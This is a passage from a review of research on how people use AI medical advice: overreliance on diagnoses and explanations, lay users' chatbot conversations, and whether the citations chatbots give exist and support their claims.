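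Clinicians in other experiments had more correct answers to lose, and wrong advice did make them lose some, both in Jabbour and colleagues' trial and among the physicians who used CORA. Training probably helps people resist bad advice, but it doesn't fully protect them.

With LLM explanations, physicians' confidence was moderately correlated with whether they were right (0.49), compared with almost no correlation without AI (0.08). Accuracy scores don't show this benefit, but it could matter in practice because a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient. Among lay people, by contrast, LLM explanations of wrong advice weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

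### Seeing the AI first

Half of the lay people and half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. For both groups, final accuracy was about the same in either order.

People seem to have deferred more when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians given LLM explanations, the share was 19.0 points higher, the largest increase of any format. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the physicians' resistance, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The flaw in the measure matters less here, because random assignment should have spread skill evenly between the two orders. But with 153 physicians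 in eight groups, each group had only about 19, so a 19-point difference is roughly four physicians.

### Naming the condition and knowing what to do

A patient at home has to decide whether to see a doctor, and how soon. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a Google experiment on this decision. Researchers showed 2,345 people photographs and medical histories from real skin cases and asked them to imagine the cases were their own. One group researched the case with their usual tools, such as web search. A second used a prototype AI, which displayed three to seven possible conditions with textbook images and details of symptoms and treatments. A third used the same screen, but a panel of dermatologists supplied the list of conditions, to show what a near-perfect AI could achieve.

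| | Usual tools | AI's list | Dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the condition correctly | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Chose the right next step | 60.1% | No significant gain | 62.95% |

The first row comes from Lutton (2026), in *Managed Healthcare Executive*, and the second from Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*. (Google's own account gives 63.5% for the last figure.)

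The AI helped people name what they saw. More of them guessed (62%, compared with 41% using the usual tools), and more of their guesses were right (about 37%, compared with 19%). Even so, most people who guessed with the AI's help were wrong, and they were more confident than the control group.

Even when the list came from dermatologists, almost two-thirds of people didn't name the condition, and their choice of next step barely improved. Sayres and Liu suggest that one reason is that the text described each condition in general and didn't account for how severe the particular case was. People had good information about the disease but no justification for any particular course of action. Those who used the AI were also slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have (30%, against 27% with the usual tools). The experiment had no group that saw the list without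 pictures or details, so it can't show what those added.

In an earlier Google study, 110 people tried a similar app on their own skin problems and then saw a clinician. They relied heavily on matching their skin to the textbook images. They got better at naming their condition, though they were still usually wrong. The clinicians found the app helpful in 92% of cases, partly because they and the patient could both look at it during the consultation. It may be more realistic to use patient-facing explanations this way, with a clinician present who can correct them.

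### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot has to rely on what the user types, whereas the AI in the skin experiments already had the photograph. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. They randomly assigned each person to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source the person liked. Participants then had to say what might be wrong and what they would do about it.

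When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. When people worked with the same models, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. Compared with the control group, they were worse at identifying the condition and no better at choosing what to do. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines identified the condition in over 40% of cases.

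Much of the loss came before the chatbot had given any advice. Two volunteers described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get help immediately. The other wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and a rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal. If the second volunteer had asked for an explanation, GPT-4o could have accurately explained why these symptoms fit a migraine. That would have helped only if it had added that a sudden onset would change the advice, because the volunteer didn't know that it mattered.

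The rest of the loss came afterwards. Bean, Rocher and colleagues report in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that the chatbots often mixed good and bad recommendations and that users struggled to tell them apart. Some users also ignored a correct diagnosis. Overreliance is therefore only part of the public's problem with AI advice. The lay people in Xu and colleagues' study saw one clear answer at a time and leaned towards it, while the chatbot users had to pick the good advice out of a long conversation.

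These were the leading models of late 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. That alone may not help much, since the older models already scored 94.9% when given all the details of a case. A chatbot that asked every user with a headache how quickly it came on would remove one cause of failure, and a trial like this one could measure the effect.

### Health literacy and habit

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot replies about problems such as heartburn and chest pain. On average, 75% of participants accepted an accurate reply as accurate and 23% accepted an inaccurate one. So people could often tell good advice from bad when they had no medical task to complete and were reading short replies about familiar complaints. They did worst on symptoms for which bad advice matters a good deal, with 36% accepting wrong advice about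 a headache with disturbed vision and 27% accepting wrong advice about chest pain.

Health literacy had no significant association with how much people trusted the replies, but the survey was unlikely to detect one because participants rated their own literacy and only six rated it as low. The researchers also judged the accuracy of the replies without asking a clinician.

In an experiment reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know where the answers came from rated inaccurate AI answers roughly as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and said they would act on them in much the same way.

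A habit of relying on AI may affect how people judge its advice as much as their knowledge does. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed people a patient's hospital discharge instructions next to GPT-4o's version of them. For some participants, the researchers had altered critical medical details at three places in the AI's version. In both experiments, with 338 students and 563 online workers, people trusted the accurate version more. But accuracy made less difference to those who said they habitually relied on AI, even though they could compare the AI's version with the original. Putting the key passages in bold didn't help. The researchers couldn't assign habits at random, so people who dislike checking things may use AI more, rather than AI use making people check less.

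None of these studies tested whether a different kind of explanation would work better for people with low health literacy. *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, a survey in Istanbul, calls for trials of layered explanations and other formats matched to the reader's literacy. It recommends that researchers record both what people say they think and what they do after reading the explanations.

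## Do the sources that AI cites support what it says?

Most lay people can't test an explanation of a diagnosis, but they can open a link. A citation also appears to show where a chatbot's answer came from, which is otherwise unclear. Whether it does depends on how the software produced the citation.

### How a citation gets there

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches for relevant text before the LLM writes an answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual setup. Developers cut guidelines, papers or web pages into short passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a doctor asks about anticoagulants for a 72-year-old woman, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and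 adds them to the LLM's input. The LLM then writes an answer with links to those passages.

Some software can write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. An LLM with no search tool can also produce references from its training alone. It generates the authors, title and journal the same way it generates any other text, so the reference may be real, partly wrong or invented. In all these cases, the user just sees a sentence with a link or footnote.

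Software can show where an answer came from only if it retrieves the sources before writing, because a page it finds later can't have contributed to the answer. When a model cites a paper from memory, it may have learned from that paper in training, but nobody can tell whether the sentence came from that paper or from the many others that make the same point. Even after retrieval, an LLM with the European guideline in its input may take the treatment threshold from its training and cite the guideline anyway. A researcher could test this by changing the threshold in the retrieved passage from 2 points to 3 and seeing whether the answer changes.

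A source added after a recommendation is made can still be part of its justification, like the guideline the cardiologist looked up only when she wrote her letter.

### Four things to measure

Suppose a chatbot gives the woman an answer with five statements, and somebody checks them all.

| Statement | Source shown | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation makes strokes more likely | A hospital's web page | Supports the statement |
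| The European guideline advises an anticoagulant at 2 points | The guideline | Supports the statement |
| The dose is the same in kidney disease | A real page about the drug | No mention of kidneys |
| Her risk of bleeding is low | A journal article | No such article |
| She should stop taking aspirin | None | Nothing to check |

Researchers measure four properties of such an answer:

- existence, the share of cited sources that are real (here 3 of 4, or 75%);
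- coverage, the share of statements that carry a source (4 of 5, or 80%);
- support, or grounding, the share of statements that the cited source backs up (2 of the 4 cited statements, or 50%, but only 40% of all five);
- source quality, which depends on who published the page, how current it is and what evidence lies behind it.

A stricter definition of support requires every statement in the answer to have a source that backs it, and this answer would not meet it. Published percentages therefore mean little unless readers know what the researchers counted and what total they divided it by.

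The share of claims counted as supported also depends on how strictly support is defined. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an LLM checked 200 claims about rare diseases against the abstracts of the papers cited for them. It judged that the abstract directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the other 46%, the abstract was on the same topic but didn't contain the claim. The same result could be advertised as 53% supported or 99% not contradicted. The full papers, which the LLM didn't read, may have supported some of the remaining claims.

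Different rules apply when the source is a patient's own record. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a claim passes only if the cited entry belongs to the right patient and hospital stay and fits the claim's timing. A kidney test from two years ago is a real entry, but it doesn't support a statement about how the patient's kidneys are working today.

### Invented references

The easiest check is whether a cited source exists, and early chatbots often failed it. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* reported in 2023 that 47% of ChatGPT's references were invented. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical topics and scored the errors. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had the worst score, 11, while Elicit and SciSpace, two tools for searching research papers, scored 1. Bing could also search the web, so search alone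 did not prevent the errors.

Some recent models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, and between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which leaves the reader with less to check but is better than giving invented ones.

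Some of the alarming figures in the news describe older systems. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that the references from five chatbots were on average 40% complete. The researchers ran those tests in February 2025, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, and used ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022.

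Invented references now also appear in the medical literature that retrieval tools search. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A chatbot could therefore cite a real paper that supports some of its claims with invented references, and checking that the cited paper exists would not reveal the problem.

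### Checking claims against the cited pages

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built SourceCheckup, an automated check of whether cited sources support an LLM's claims. They took 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and five LLMs answered all 1,200 questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into single claims and compared each claim with downloaded copies of all the pages cited in that answer. A claim counted as supported if at least one page backed it, even if the answer cited that page beside a different sentence.

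| Model | Working links | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The model with search gave almost no dead links, but nearly a third of its statements still lacked support. The Internet Archive rarely held old copies of the pages behind the other models' dead links, which indicates that most of those links were invented rather than pages that had since disappeared.

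Letting GPT-4 mark its own work seems odd, so Wu and colleagues compared its judgments with those of three doctors on 284 pairs of claims and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, and the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. Doctors also checked 110 claims from the search-enabled model that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, and they agreed with GPT-4 on 105.

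The 69.4% figure reflects both missing sources and sources that don't support the text, though. GPT-4 with web search gave no source in over 20% of its answers, even though the researchers had asked for sources. If those answers were of average length, they account for about two-thirds of the unsupported statements. In the answers that did cite something, roughly 87% of statements would then have had support (0.694 ÷ 0.8). Missing sources were probably the larger problem, and a user can see at a glance when an answer has none.

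The type of question also mattered. About 80% of the search-enabled model's answers were fully supported on questions from the Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% on those from Reddit. A single page can answer "What are the symptoms of gout?", but patients ask about their own combination of symptoms, drugs and worries. Some of their questions also start from a false premise, which an LLM may accept.

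These models are now almost three years old, and the exact percentages say little about current ones.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google now shows an AI Overview, a summary written by its LLM Gemini, above the ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, for which physicians wrote down what a good answer should contain. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions. The overviews with sources cited 8.5 pages on average.

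The overviews contained 24,060 statements (each a paragraph or bullet point). Of these, 20.8% were factual but had no citation, 17.8% were headings or conversational text, and 10.9% couldn't be judged because a cited page was unreadable. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the remaining 12,175 statements. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

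Of all factual statements, cited and uncited, only about 40% had a citation that supported them (0.567 × 12,175 ÷ 17,171). This is closer to what Wu and colleagues measured, but it doesn't show that citations have become worse since 2024, because Agnoli and colleagues used different questions and accepted only the pages attached to the statement itself.

A classifier called HallOumi estimated how likely each cited page was to support a sentence. It checked the page in overlapping sections, and the sentence passed if any section reached a probability of 50%. A statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. This last rule is lenient, since a bullet point with one supported sentence and one invented one counts as supported.

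In other ways HallOumi was too strict. Two human coders judged 100 statements between them and found 67 supported and 33 unsupported. HallOumi agreed on 51 of the 67 (76.1%) and 30 of the 33 (90.9%). It therefore missed about a quarter of the supported statements and wrongly passed about a tenth of the others. If p is the true share with support, HallOumi should report

0.761p + 0.091(1 − p)

The reported figure was 47.1%, which becomes 56.7% after correction. The interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction rests on only 100 statements. The coders had no clinical training, and only one of them judged each statement.

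Other audits of AI Overviews have had better results. Haofei Xu and two co-authors, whom Agnoli and colleagues cite, found that only 11% of claims were unsupported on non-medical searches. Xu's team used simpler questions and a different checker, so the medical subject matter may not be the only reason for the gap.

About 9% of the overviews cited no sources. This was more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), although high-risk questions need citations more if citations are meant as a safeguard. Much of the difference seems to come from the length of the questions, because HealthBench includes conversations with several turns, which the researchers pasted whole into the search box. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the kind of search most people make, the gap was much smaller, with no source in 7.5% of high-risk overviews and 4.3% of low-risk ones.

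### Why better citations didn't mean better answers

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overview contained such a claim in 22.2% of these cases.

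One would expect well-grounded overviews to score higher, but the correlation between grounding and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, or practically nothing. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4%, and those with sources 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

- The cited pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so sticking to them doesn't help.
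- Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training and little on the pages it retrieves.
- The software may produce the answer first and find matching pages afterwards, in which case the citations don't show where the answer came from.

Under either of the last two explanations, the citations would not be provenance in the strict sense. The audit can't show which of the three is correct. Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval, but altering a retrieved page, as with the treatment threshold above, would test more directly whether the pages affect the answers.

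The near-zero correlation could also arise because grounding scores don't measure omissions. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, yet an overview that omits a vital warning can still get a perfect grounding score. Errors by the checker would weaken any correlation further, especially with only about four checkable statements per cited overview. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence against Gemini's use of its sources than it first appears, but it does mean that readers can't assume a well-sourced overview is a good one.

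### Which sources do chatbots choose?

A page can fully support a statement and still be a poor source. Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in AI overviews with the top five ordinary search results for the same question. The overviews cited 44.4% of those results. Britain's National Health Service made up 1.5% of the overviews' citations and 3.1% of the ordinary results, while the commercial site WebMD made up 2.0% of the citations and 1.4% of the results. The overviews' sources also did slightly worse on four of six standard checks for health websites, such as whether the page has a visible date or an identifiable medical authority.

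ChatGPT seems to choose fairly reputable health sources. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in January 2026, asked for links each time and classified the 615 pages it cited. They counted 75.7% as established institutional sources. That category includes Wikipedia, the most cited source at 10.7%, followed by the Mayo Clinic (9.9%) and the Cleveland Clinic (9.8%). Excluding Wikipedia from the category lowers its share to 65%.

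Most of the pages gave readers little help in judging them. Nearly two-thirds named no author, 60.8% listed no references, and 40.7% were undated or dated from before 2020. But such signs are a poor guide to quality. A statement that a medical professional had reviewed the page appeared on 71.1% of commercial health sites but only 13.4% of government pages. Every Wikipedia page listed references, compared with 13.3% of pages from medical institutions. A patient who followed the usual advice to look for a reviewer's name would often prefer a commercial site to a government one. Agnoli and colleagues similarly found that overviews whose sources passed more of the transparency checks were very slightly less accurate and complete.

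AI products also differ in how credible their cited sources are. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims from topics prone to misinformation, not all of them medical. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited non-credible ones unusually often.

Restricting a chatbot to approved sources makes it clearer where its answers come from, but users then have to trust whoever approves the sources. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician who reports for CBS News, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects and found that it got some things right and others wrong. The chatbot's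 health answers cite agencies under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If an agency's page is wrong, an answer can match it word for word and still be wrong, and checking the answer against the page would not reveal the error.

Users also can't tell from citations what a chatbot has stopped discussing. The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that America.gov at first contradicted some of the president's false claims, then stopped answering certain political questions. If a chatbot similarly stopped answering questions on a health topic, the citations in its other answers would look just as official.

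### Tools for clinicians

OpenEvidence, the best-known AI search tool for doctors, retrieves passages from a curated set of medical sources and cites them. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* repeats the company's figure that over 40% of US physicians consult OpenEvidence daily, but found only eleven published evaluations of the tool by January 2026.

OpenEvidence's references appear to be real. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 questions and confirmed none as invented. Most of the references were recent and came from prominent journals. However, the researchers did not check whether the references supported the text, and a doctor between appointments is unlikely to have time to check about 33 citations per answer.

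Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search. Using 620 real questions from doctors, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. The physicians rated OpenEvidence higher on accuracy, usefulness, completeness, source quality and ease of verification. Its lead was largest on source quality, where the share of comparisons it won was 38.8 percentage points higher than the share it lost.

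That result is strong evidence of what physicians prefer, but weaker evidence about the sources. The main figures come from physicians who saw only the text of the answers, without the citations. They had to judge which answer had "more authoritative source material" from whatever guidelines or studies the text mentioned. Results were similar in the smaller group who saw the citations, but those physicians were also asked to state a preference, not to open the pages and compare them with the claims. The physicians also hardly agreed on which answers were easier to verify, scoring 9% on a scale where zero is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement.

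OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions, emailed the survey and collected the data, although outside researchers agreed on the plan and analyzed the results. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey. About half of the respondents had an OpenEvidence account, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another evaluation, with 12 reviewers at a single institution, found general-purpose models did better. Spichak, a journalist who covered that dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, points to a lack of independent evaluations of whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

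A check like SourceCheckup would fill part of the gap, since it needs only the answers and the cited pages. It would be harder to run on OpenEvidence than on a consumer chatbot, because many of the journal articles that doctors rely on are behind paywalls, and an abstract often leaves out the dose, subgroup or side effect that the doctor asked about.

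## Does showing sources help people tell good advice from bad?

An unsupported citation does less harm if readers notice that it is unsupported. They have to suspect that the answer may be wrong, open the source and see that it doesn't support the answer, and then act on what they found. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, call these steps scepticism, verification and reliance, and point out that people can try to verify an answer and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. The CORA study is unusual because every participant had to read and judge the sources before deciding.

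### What physicians did with CORA's citations

In this experiment, CORA, the dermatology assistant from the first section, searched guidelines and a textbook. It used Llama-4 Scout, an LLM that a clinic could run on its own computers, to write the answers. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, physicians chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

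Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to rate support separately from whether they thought CORA was right. To make the reading easy, they showed at most five passages per question, with the relevant sentences highlighted by software that wasn't given CORA's choice. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's prestige couldn't affect the ratings.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as noted in the first section. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, the physician dropped a right answer that CORA had agreed with.

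The table covers the 219 decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Physician's view of the passages | CORA right: physician switched to its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept her right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more willing to follow CORA when a passage seemed to support it, whether CORA was right or wrong. They gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

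By the same counts, the physicians saw support in 71% of the cases where CORA was right (121 of 171), but also in 48% of those where it was wrong (23 of 48). When they saw support, CORA was right 84% of the time (121 of 144), and when they saw none, it was still right 67% of the time (50 of 75). The physicians relied on perceived support heavily, though it was only weak evidence that CORA was right.

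The physicians would have scored higher by ignoring the passages and copying CORA. They were right in 141 of the 219 disagreements, while CORA was right in 171. Following CORA only when a passage seemed to support it would have given the right answer in 146. But physicians who copy CORA can't catch its mistakes, which the citations were supposed to help them do.

### Did the citations cause the mistakes?

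According to the study's abstract, citations "created" this asymmetry. The experiment can't establish that, because it didn't randomly assign which passages seemed supportive, and differences in the physicians' knowledge could produce the same pattern. Suppose two dermatologists choose the right drug for a rash, one from experience and the other by guessing. CORA recommends a different drug and cites a passage that mentions it. The experienced dermatologist notices that the passage concerns a later stage of the disease, marks it as unsupportive and keeps her answer. The one who guessed recognises the drug's name, marks the passage as supportive and switches, but he might have switched without the passage.

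The small numbers are a lesser problem. The intervals for the 23 and 25 decisions are wide (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%) but don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The size of the gap is much less certain. Up to three physicians answered the same question, so one misleading passage could account for three of the 23 decisions, and the intervals allow for differences between physicians but not between questions.

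A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody saw CORA's answers without citations. Overall, physicians kept 64.6% of their right answers when CORA was wrong, but the experiment can't show whether citations raised or lowered that share. It also can't show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the sources, from the advice itself or from thinking about the question a second time.

The choice of questions also makes it harder to apply the result to clinics. The researchers used only the 45.5% of questions for which CORA's search had rated its own findings sufficient. A doctor with an unusual patient may get passages that fit less well. Exam questions also have fixed answers, which can become outdated. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA when it was wrong, but a guideline may have changed since the question was written. In that case, some of the 15 switches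 counted as harmful could be correct by current standards.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and propose the right follow-up experiment. It would pair correct and incorrect answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic, and would include answers with no passages. Until someone runs it, the existing study is good evidence that physicians can misjudge a citation even when they read it, but weak evidence that citations make them worse at resisting bad advice.

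### An experiment in which sources helped

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult trivia questions, each with two possible answers, along with replies from an imaginary AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. Both right and wrong replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

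| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

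Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in many of the medical experiments. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a safeguard should. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the last two rows are the more realistic comparison. Adding sources to an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers by 5.9 points, but people still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

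This is consistent with the CORA result, because the two studies compared different things. Kim and colleagues compared showing sources with showing none, while the CORA figures compare passages that seemed supportive with passages that didn't. The sources also differed. Theta's links led to real and mostly accurate pages, even when its answer was wrong, so opening one could expose the mistake. For example, someone told that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil could see from a page of population figures that this is false. CORA's LLM wrote its answers from the passages it cited, so its errors may have come from misreading a passage that a physician could misread in the same way.

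Kim and colleagues' result is therefore closer to a best case for showing sources. Real citations often fail to support the claims beside them, as the previous section showed, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

### How often do people check?

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. They opened a source and then answered correctly in only about 9% of the cases where Theta gave a wrong answer with sources (57 of 616).

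Sources seem to have helped even some people who never opened them. When Theta was wrong, people who were shown sources but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people without sources. Seeing links may have made people slow down, and they did spend longer on those questions. But participants chose whether to click, so the comparison is rough.

Other studies have measured checking in different ways. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and recorded whether they moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about where they looked for health information online. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight public claims, such as one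 about whether a windmill ever produces as much energy as it took to build. Each claim had two evidence documents, one click away on the same screen.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a link | 22–28% of answers with links |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 193 of 1,976 answers (10%) |
| Yun and Bickmore | Reporting a cross-check of a chatbot's health information | 12 of 63 users (19%) |
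| Warren and colleagues | Opening both documents for every claim | 64% of participants |

The health survey is the most relevant to patients, although it is small and depends on what people remember. Thirty of the 63 chatbot users said they had followed the advice. Even if everyone who cross-checked the advice also followed it, at least 18 people followed advice they hadn't checked. But chatbot users weren't simply credulous, since they followed chatbots' advice less often than people followed information from search engines, health websites or social media. They also checked it less often, perhaps because some never intended to follow it.

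Warren and colleagues' figure is much higher than the others, and only three of their participants opened no evidence. But the documents were easy to reach, and the participants' whole task was to decide whether to use the AI's verdict, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is trying to learn about the rash. For comparison, Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people opened links for only about 7% of answers to health questions. The higher figure is better read as what people can do when checking is easy and expected.

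*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) contains the same numbers, but it is not a replication. Sun, one of Warren's co-authors, reprinted their paper as a chapter of this doctoral thesis.

Participants in that experiment used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment can't show that the evidence was responsible for this apparent good judgement, because every participant had access to it. They could also choose to "do more research", which made it easy to turn down a doubtful verdict.

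One finding does come from random assignment. Among people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the sources. Kim and colleagues also found slightly fewer clicks with explanations, though the difference could be due to chance. This is a problem for medical chatbots, which usually place a fluent explanation above the links.

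### Do people check because they distrust the AI?

People who check an AI's sources tend to trust it less. Ding and colleagues found lower trust in answers whose citations people had looked at, and Warren and colleagues found that people who used the evidence more often reported less trust in the system (a correlation of −0.29). This is probably partly because people who already distrust the AI are more likely to check it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

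Reading the source may also lower trust. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each answer was justified. People who had opened a source gave ratings 0.25 points lower than people who hadn't when Theta was right, and 0.79 points lower when it was wrong. If distrust before clicking were the only cause, the two gaps should be about the same, unless the wrong answers already looked weaker.

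If distrust prompts people to check sources, then sources will help least those who already trust the AI, and these people are the most likely to follow its mistaken advice. A link can also increase people's trust in the AI even if they never open it.

### Citations as signs of authority

Ding and colleagues gave some participants irrelevant citations, taken at random from other people's questions. They report that even these raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even the relevant citations didn't show where an answer came from, because the software wrote each answer first and then searched for matching pages.

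Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar result in a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, with or without references. References raised trust, and broken or invented ones raised it just as much as valid ones. The effect of references was larger among people without a college degree. It wasn't significant for the questions about how often adults need vaccines and about universal healthcare, so the evidence is weaker for health than for the nine topics together. Both experiments measured people's trust rather than their decisions.

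Doctors' ratings have a similar limitation. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that includes references in its text and previews the cited passages. They rated UroBot's sources as verifiable 84% of the time, compared with 35% for ChatGPT's. But they also judged more of UroBot's recommendations to be correct (73% compared with 50%), so they may have trusted it more for that reason. The experiment tested whether urologists valued the sources but didn't test whether the sources helped them reject wrong advice.

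Hiding the names of sources doesn't solve the problem. CORA's physicians didn't know which guideline or textbook they were reading but still saw support for wrong answers. When Warren and colleagues also left out the names, some participants looked for other signs of reliability, most often statistics. Names can also be useful, since a doctor who sees that a passage comes from an old edition has a reason to doubt it.

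### When a citation works as a check

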